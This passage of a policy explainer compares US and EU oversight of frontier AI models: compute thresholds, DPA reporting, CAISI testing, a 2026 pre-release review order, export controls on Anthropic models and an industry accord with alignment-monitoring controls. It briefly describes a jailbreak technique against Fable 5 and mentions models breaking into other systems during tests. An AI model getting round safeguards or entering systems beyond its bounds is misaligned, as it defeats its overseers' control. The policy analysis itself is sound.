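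For the test results, the order relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write within 270 days. Until the guidance was ready, companies that had red-teamed their models on any of four subjects had to hand over the results: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

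The order did not require a model to pass any test. A developer could report that its model gave an amateur real help with growing a pathogen, release it the next day, and still comply. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a signatory has to withhold or restrict a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. A US official who read the developer's report could have pressed it to wait or looked for another legal power, but section 4.2 provided no way to stop a release. The section also contained no penalties, so enforcement depended on the statute it was based on.

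Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models. These reports would have given officials a rough check on developers' own figures. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second can perform at most 8.6 × 10^24 operations in a day, so a developer with only that cluster could not have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in a week.

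### The interim thresholds

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

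The biology threshold can cover models that fall outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 1.0 × 10^23, operations. This is just over the threshold, but the model is too small and too specialised to meet the definition. The interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold, so the model's developer would have been wise to report.

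Almost no general model that existed at the time reached the threshold, so Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described the disclosures as concerning future large models.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The number of chips is the cluster threshold divided by the peak speed of one chip. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when Biden signed the order, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format:

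10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

The order used the theoretical maximum speed, so utilisation doesn't affect the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. The number does depend on precision, which the order did not specify. An H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so half as many chips would reach the threshold.

Using the speed on a chip's data sheet can halve it again, because chip makers often advertise speeds "with sparsity". These speeds assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation because they are zero, which is rarely true in ordinary training. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is Nvidia's figure with sparsity.

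| Format | H100 chips needed, without sparsity | H100 chips needed, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 25,300 |

The owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore have been below the threshold or well above it. The words "for training AI" suggest a format that developers actually use for training, but some developers train in 8 bits, so a cautious owner would have reported once it had about 50,500 chips.

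Newer chips lower the number further. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so about 44,000 would be enough, or 22,000 with 8-bit operations.

A developer could also cross the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster. At 16-bit precision, Meta's 16,384 H100s had only a sixth of the capacity that triggered reporting, but they could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in 181 days. The order counted only machines in the same data centre, so a company that split its chips between two sites might not have had to report either site.

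### The Defense Production Act

As Lawfare pointed out in February 2026, the 2023 order relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act rather than the Act's core powers in Title I, which let the government compel companies to meet defence needs. Title VII allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

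Many Republicans thought this was a misuse of the Act. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota objected that there was no national emergency over AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member from South Carolina argued that any AI emergency would be permanent, so the new powers had no natural end. She called the use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who took the same view.

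Other critics focused on the Act's purpose. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told lawmakers that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, based its argument on the Act's definition of "national defense" and on the Act's history, saying that earlier presidents had used it for tangible problems of supply and production.

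The administration wanted these reports because it considered AI a threat to national security. The Commerce Department gave more detailed reasons in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, intelligence equipment and security software already use AI, so the government has to know how many American companies can build the most capable models. The department said the government also has to know whether the models are reliable enough for military products, whether an enemy could disable them, and what an enemy could do with them.

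The objection about emergencies is the weaker one. The information power, as the department quoted it, does not require an emergency, and the department regularly uses it to survey industries. Chilson's objection is harder to answer, because whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon is a very different question from whether American factories can supply the army. The department connected the two by saying that the results could show where the government needed to invest in defences. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify questions about almost any dangerous technology.

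No court appears to have ruled on the point before the order ended, and the argument has continued since. Lawfare discussed Biden's use of the Act again when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was reportedly threatening to use it against Anthropic. Lawfare concluded that the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but that a demand under Title I would be a much bigger step than a demand for information.

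### The survey and the proposed quarterly reports

The Commerce Department sent its first demands on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act bars the department from publishing the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the companies disclosed or how useful it was.

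A single survey could not provide the continuous reporting that the order called for, so in September 2024 the department proposed a permanent system:

| What the company would do | When |
|---|---|
| Notify the department of reportable runs and clusters planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the department's questions about them | Within 30 days |
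| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | Within 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | Within 7 days |
| Confirm that it has nothing new to report | In each of the seven quarters after its last notification |

A developer planning to start a training run of 10^26 operations on 1 September would have had to give notice by 15 April. The AI Act has no fixed dates of this kind. A developer that decided on a run in late April and used 100,000 H100s could in theory have finished it before the next quarterly notification in July, but companies reserve that much computing power long in advance.

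The proposal kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and partly clarified how to count them. Training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and a combined multiplication and addition counted as two operations. For clusters, the department raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, and specified a peak speed "without sparsity". This last change would have narrowed the range for the H100 to between 50,500 and 101,000 chips. A range remained because the department still did not name a precision. Biology models were to have a separate survey.

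The rule would have applied to US companies and their foreign branches, to US citizens and permanent residents, and to anyone located in the United States. It did not exempt universities or other non-profit organisations. But the department estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Zero was a serious possibility because the department said the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

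### Foreign developers on American chips

A foreign developer could avoid these duties while renting American computing power from abroad. So the order also directed the department to require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking.

The Department of Commerce (2024) published the proposed rule on 29 January and took comments until 29 April. According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), a cloud company would have had to report a transaction within 15 days of it taking place or of the company knowing about it. A company would have counted as knowing about a transaction if it was aware that one was highly probable. In one of the rule's examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines. Under the order, the report had to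 identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run.

Under the order, foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have had to report such runs to the American company, which would have passed the reports on to the department and cut off resellers that did not cooperate.

Until the department set its own criteria, the order's interim test for these runs was narrower than the one for American developers. It covered only models that needed more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, so it excluded training on a slower cluster, however long the run. The proposed rule left the technical conditions for the Secretary to publish later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* called the resulting definition broad. Cloud companies could also have had difficulty applying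 it, because they know how many chips a customer rents but may not know whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one.

### Whether any model crossed the line in time

The department had not finished either rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Nobody is known to have released a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by then, and Epoch AI's data contain none up to the end of 2024.

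xAI's Grok-3, though, had very probably passed 10^26 FLOP in training before the order was revoked. xAI released the model about four weeks later, in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. On 100,000 H100s, at the utilisation Meta achieved, a run of that size takes about four and a half months and passes 10^26 after 30 days. Even with twice as many chips, the run would have passed 10^26 in December. If the estimate is right, xAI should have been reporting on the model while the order was in force. The reports are confidential, so nobody outside the company and the government can check whether it did.

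The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but the department still has authority to survey companies under the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order on defence resources. A later administration could therefore send AI developers a similar survey without a new order on AI, although it would face the same legal objections.

### The voluntary testing agreements

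The testing body that the Commerce Department set up after the 2023 order is still operating. In August 2024, the body, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

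The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the institute's core work remained much the same. It still tested models for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

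On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure abilities that a model would otherwise refuse to show. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

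These agreements let the government run its own tests, which section 4.2 did not. But they depend on the companies' consent and are mainly about access to models, whereas the 2023 order also required information about planned training runs and the security of weights. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

The centre also has no permanent basis in law and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, within days of his arrival. Tom's Hardware attributes this to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST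 has filled in since then.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's results, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the centre's 40 evaluations because it no longer publishes them.

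By November the centre had another new name. Dinner (2026), reporting from NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, writes that an executive order had renamed AI "super intelligence" in government usage. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name and still lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among the centre's tasks.

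### The 10^26 figure in state law

California wrote the order's interim threshold into state law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

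SB 53 relies more on publication than the 2023 order did. A developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require advance notice of a training run.

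Trump could not repeal California's SB 53 as he had repealed Biden's order. Congress can override some state AI laws, but a president generally cannot do so alone, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, on an executive order about those laws. The threshold covers more models now than it did in 2024. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can change it.

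## The 2026 US order: government testing before release

The 2026 order was partly a response to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the model among the motives for the order and traces how the White House arrived at the final text.

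A May draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model before release. Trump dropped it because he thought it might stifle innovation. According to media reports, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait, then withdrew his objections once the period was cut to 30 days. The difference matters to a developer like Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5 in early June and Fable 5.1 in early September. A 90-day hold on the later model would have taken up nearly all the time between the two releases.

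### How section 3 works

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security) 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model.
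2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with the classified test and compare the result with a threshold. The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials have to keep the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
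4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order contains no compute figure, so a developer has to ask whether a model is covered and cannot work it out by itself, as it can under the AI Act or the 2023 order. Section 3 does not cover planned training runs, because a test of hacking ability needs a model to test. It also does not require developers to report how they guard their weights. A presidential memorandum of 5 June partly fills that last gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI.

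The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe it as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not limit how long the partners' early access can last or set terms for anyone else to get the model. In theory, the government and a developer could restrict access to themselves and the partners indefinitely.

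It is also unclear what happens if the 30 days run out while officials still have concerns. Nothing in section 3 lets them extend the period or stop the release. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, knowing it risked legal and financial retaliation.

The order does not make clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. It says the NSA director makes "such a determination" just after a passage about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and somebody else could apply it. Most commentators assume the director does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this because nobody outside the government could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the test. These centres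 already have secure facilities and staff who can evaluate software, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation admits that this would take extra time, which could be a problem if the centres had to assess each model within the 30 days.

The same article recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. Early access to a leading model is valuable, and Just Security reports that within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging clients to approach the agencies "proactively".

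The agencies may struggle to do the work. The Brennan Center says CISA has lost a third of its staff and almost all of its senior career officials, and that the White House wants to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little experience of testing AI models. The order also provided no new money, including for the cybersecurity clearinghouse, a Treasury-led body that is supposed to check newly found software flaws and help distribute fixes. A month of early access will not help defenders much if models find flaws faster than anyone fixes them.

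Section 3 ends with the clause against mandatory licensing, which covers the development, publication, release and distribution of models. The clause applies only to section 3, because it begins "Nothing in this section", and section 5 adds that the order does not impair any authority that agencies already have by law. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as a basis for licensing, but they keep their other powers, including export controls.

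### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, an official said the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that White House staff went through it the next day with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies agreed to it. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and the order does not require it to.

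What outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who had attended the meetings or heard about them. Most of it first appeared in Axios' *Scoop*:

- The framework covers closed models only, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself. It says explicitly that it does not restrict open models once they are out.
- A covered model has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and presents national security risks. Neither term has a clear definition.
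- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single office.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

Nolan's own source confirmed that the key terms are not clearly defined. This makes the reports more credible, although both outlets may have relied on people from the same few meetings.

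If the reports are accurate, the framework and the order define covered models differently. The order covers a model based on its score on a classified test of hacking ability, while the framework's "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. Officials may use the same test to decide what counts as a risk, which would make the two definitions equivalent, but no report says so.

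The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. An open model needs testing before release more than a closed one does, because nobody can take back its weights once they are published. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though this matters less because those companies would hardly give unreleased models to the NSA. The exclusion could help or hurt American developers of open models. They avoid the review, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

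Testing models close to release lets officials examine nearly the same product that customers will get. An early version might lack both the final skills and the final safeguards. But by the time of testing, a developer may have used the model internally for months. Nolan takes the limits on employees to mean the developer's own staff, though the wording Axios reported could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, staff would lose some of their access to the model during the review, which would restrict internal use, but only for the last month before release.

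Little more became public in the autumn. In October, Conner listed as open questions who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British press had just published a partial answer. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, then withdrew the request. The report does not say whether the request was part of the framework, but it shows that the administration was making requests about unreleased models without the public's knowledge.

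### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the classified test could have been ready, the government took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline by other means. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Filters kept it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 was the same model without some of these safeguards.

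At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive under its power to control exports of sensitive technology. The directive did not mention American users, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone to be sure of complying.

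The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

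Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow example justified a recall, all new releases would have to stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in a statute.

According to Anthropic's statement, the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Together they spent thousands of hours on the tests. A developer can therefore cooperate with government testing before release and still lose its model three days or three months later, and section 3 of the 2026 order contains no guarantee against this.

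The Commerce Department restored access in stages, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made several security commitments. The company promised to give federal officials its leading models before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring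 back the requirement if Anthropic broke them.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, that the government had asked for the limited launch, and that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

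| Model | What the government did | Legal basis | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Barred access by foreign nationals, after which Anthropic cut off all users | Export controls | 12 to 30 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same, with access for over 100 US organisations from 26 June | Export controls | 12 to 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch | None stated | 26 June to 8 July |

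OpenAI's launch resembles the process in section 3, with a preview for officials and then early access for selected partners. But the framework did not exist yet, so the administration was improvising.

It is not known whether later models went through the finished framework. ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government, Says Anthropic's Teresa Carlson* covers the September release of Fable 5.1 without mentioning a review. No report since July appears to describe the government holding back a particular model. Companies have also delayed models for their own reasons, so an outsider cannot tell from a late release who caused the delay. Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that in late November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards.

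### Whether the order amounts to licensing

Critics from the left and the right have called the arrangement de facto licensing. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He says the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI had this threat in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

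Conner is more troubled by the secrecy around this power than by the power itself. He thinks the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he says that without public rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival his family had invested in release its own. He does not claim that either has happened.

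When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball said it was really an involuntary approval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day GPT-5.6 launched, he argued that events had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer has to do to get approval. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the system an "ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

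The opposing argument rests on the text of the order, which, as Just Security's article notes, invokes no statute and disclaims any mandatory scheme. The article argues that courts would immediately stop officials who tried to require permits under the order, because even a Supreme Court sympathetic to Trump would not readily accept a new regulatory process for a huge industry without some basis in law. On this view, companies choose to take part because they get the government's endorsement, help write the rules and can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

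The article's argument is convincing about the order, but it does not refute the critics' case, because the Commerce Department relied on export controls, not the order, when it acted against Anthropic. Export controls have a statutory basis, and violations carry civil and criminal penalties, according to the same article. The order gives nobody the power to block a release, but the government can still use export controls to block one, at least for foreign users. If a company cannot check its users' nationality, that comes close to blocking the release altogether.

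No court appears to have ruled on how far the export power extends. Anthropic complied with the directive, and the government lifted it within three weeks. Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the courts to settle the question eventually. He would argue that the First Amendment protects making and using these models as a form of expression, but he concedes that national security makes that case difficult. There is some sign that judges will stand up to the administration. After the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power.

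The administration says it works with industry and has lifted burdens from it. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that Trump eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies. Officials justified the June controls by saying that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, and Trump's allies denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Yet Lutnick's statement on lifting the controls fits the critics' description better than the administration's. He wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

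The dispute is about whether a developer can refuse. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, which seems likely, the one developer known to have refused soon faced a compulsory order. This is the critics' best evidence, but it is a single case that predates the framework, and the company was already fighting the government.

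A developer skipping the review, or releasing a covered model despite officials' objections, would provide better evidence. If the government then did nothing, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper, but if it imposed export controls, the critics would be right. The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, a record of when each developer submitted and released its models, and the text of the framework would also help, especially anything in the text on what happens to a developer that declines. Until some of this becomes public, "licensing" is a fair description of June and early July 2026, except that there was no published standard. There is too little public evidence to say whether it also describes the months since then.

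### The September accord

In the autumn the White House added a set of promises by the companies. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the leading models should have four layers of control:

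- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during both training and use, including dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same things
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

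The accord covers training, which section 3 of the order barely covers. It also addresses the summer's break-ins during tests, since the controls should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways. But its auditors examine a company's controls, while the NSA tests what the model itself can do, so a company could have well-run controls and still have a very dangerous model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency or technical standards for what an auditor has to test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models before release, has not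 signed the accord.

The Federal Trade Commission may offer an indirect route to enforcement. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the suggestion that the commission could punish companies that break public promises. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility, particularly that companies choose their own auditors without a government licence. This also lets a company choose a lenient auditor. Cato criticises the accord for leaving open when and on what grounds the government can intervene, the question the June export controls had raised.

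On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a member. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the group a role in enforcing the accord. The task force is due to report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. That would be about the beginning of February 2027. On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Reuters report does not mention a law requiring this.

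The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
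| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards within the company for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting at which independent board members check compliance (as an aim) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies gave themselves four weeks, over Christmas, to hire an auditor. That is feasible for those that already work with outside testers, but it leaves little time to look for a new one. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and there is no commitment to publish their findings. The last item, the board meeting, is weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to hold it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement that the controls should monitor models' alignment in "critical areas".

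### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can make these voluntary arrangements mandatory. Members have put forward several proposals, two of which the Congressional Research Service listed in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 deals more directly with the largest models and would set up frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing.

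Two more bills followed in the summer. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would put oversight of the leading models under a civilian-led federal framework. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", which directly challenges the NSA's role under the order. Conner describes this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problem. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the restriction, companies can challenge it in court and Congress can overrule it.

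The companies are asking for something similar. Anthropic called for a statutory process on the day it lost access to its models, and an OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so a bill may need enough votes to override a veto. None of the four proposals appears to have become law. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

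## Five example models under EU and US rules

A company with a leading model has to check its position under the AI Act and the 2026 order separately, because they define the models they cover in unrelated ways. The five invented examples below show how much the results can differ, and what the 2023 order would have added. Each developer is American and has a turnover of €20 billion. Each model comes from a new training run starting on 1 January 2027, and the developers of A to D plan to sell their models in the EU. The results for the 2023 order are based on the same facts set in 2024, when the interim thresholds applied.

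"Disputed" means the answer depends on a contested or uncertain reading of the law. "Unpublished" means it depends on the classified threshold or on the framework the White House has kept private.

| Model | Rules | Covered? | When oversight starts | Who tests | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** closed, general, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, strong at hacking | AI Act | Yes, by compute | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross 10^25 | Developer and, under the Code, independent evaluators; the AI Office can too | Designation, a fine of up to €600 million, an order to withdraw the model |
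| | 2023 order | Yes, by compute | When the developer plans the run | Developer | Enforcement under the Defense Production Act |
| | 2026 order | Very likely, by hacking score (unpublished) | When the developer asks | Government, for up to 30 days | No breach, but a risk of pressure or export controls |
| **B:** open-weight, general, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | AI Act | Yes, by compute | As for A | As for A | As for A, but withdrawal cannot reach existing copies |
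| | 2023 order | No | Never | Nobody | Nothing |
| | 2026 order | No, because it is open (unpublished) | Never | Nobody | Nothing under the order |
| **C:** trained on biological sequences, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | AI Act | No, because it is not general-purpose | Never | Nobody | Nothing |
| | 2023 order | Yes, by the biology threshold (disputed) | When the developer plans the run | Developer | Enforcement under the Defense Production Act |
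| | 2026 order | Probably not (unpublished) | Never | Nobody | Nothing |
| **D:** closed, general, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the best models | AI Act | In practice, only if the Commission designates it (disputed) | When the Commission informs the developer | As for A, after designation | No extra duties before designation; fines possible afterwards |
| | 2023 order | No | Never | Nobody | Nothing |
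| | 2026 order | Probably, by hacking score (unpublished) | When the developer asks | Government, for up to 30 days | As for A |
| **E:** general, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for internal use only | AI Act | Depends on the research exemption and on what the company uses it for (disputed) | As for A, if the Act applies | As for A, if the Act applies | As for A, if the Act applies |
| | 2023 order | Yes, by compute | When the developer plans the run | Developer | Enforcement under the Defense Production Act |
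| | 2026 order | Possibly, by hacking score (unpublished) | When the developer asks, but the 30 days never begin | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers the model | No breach, but export controls could bar foreign staff |

### The less obvious results

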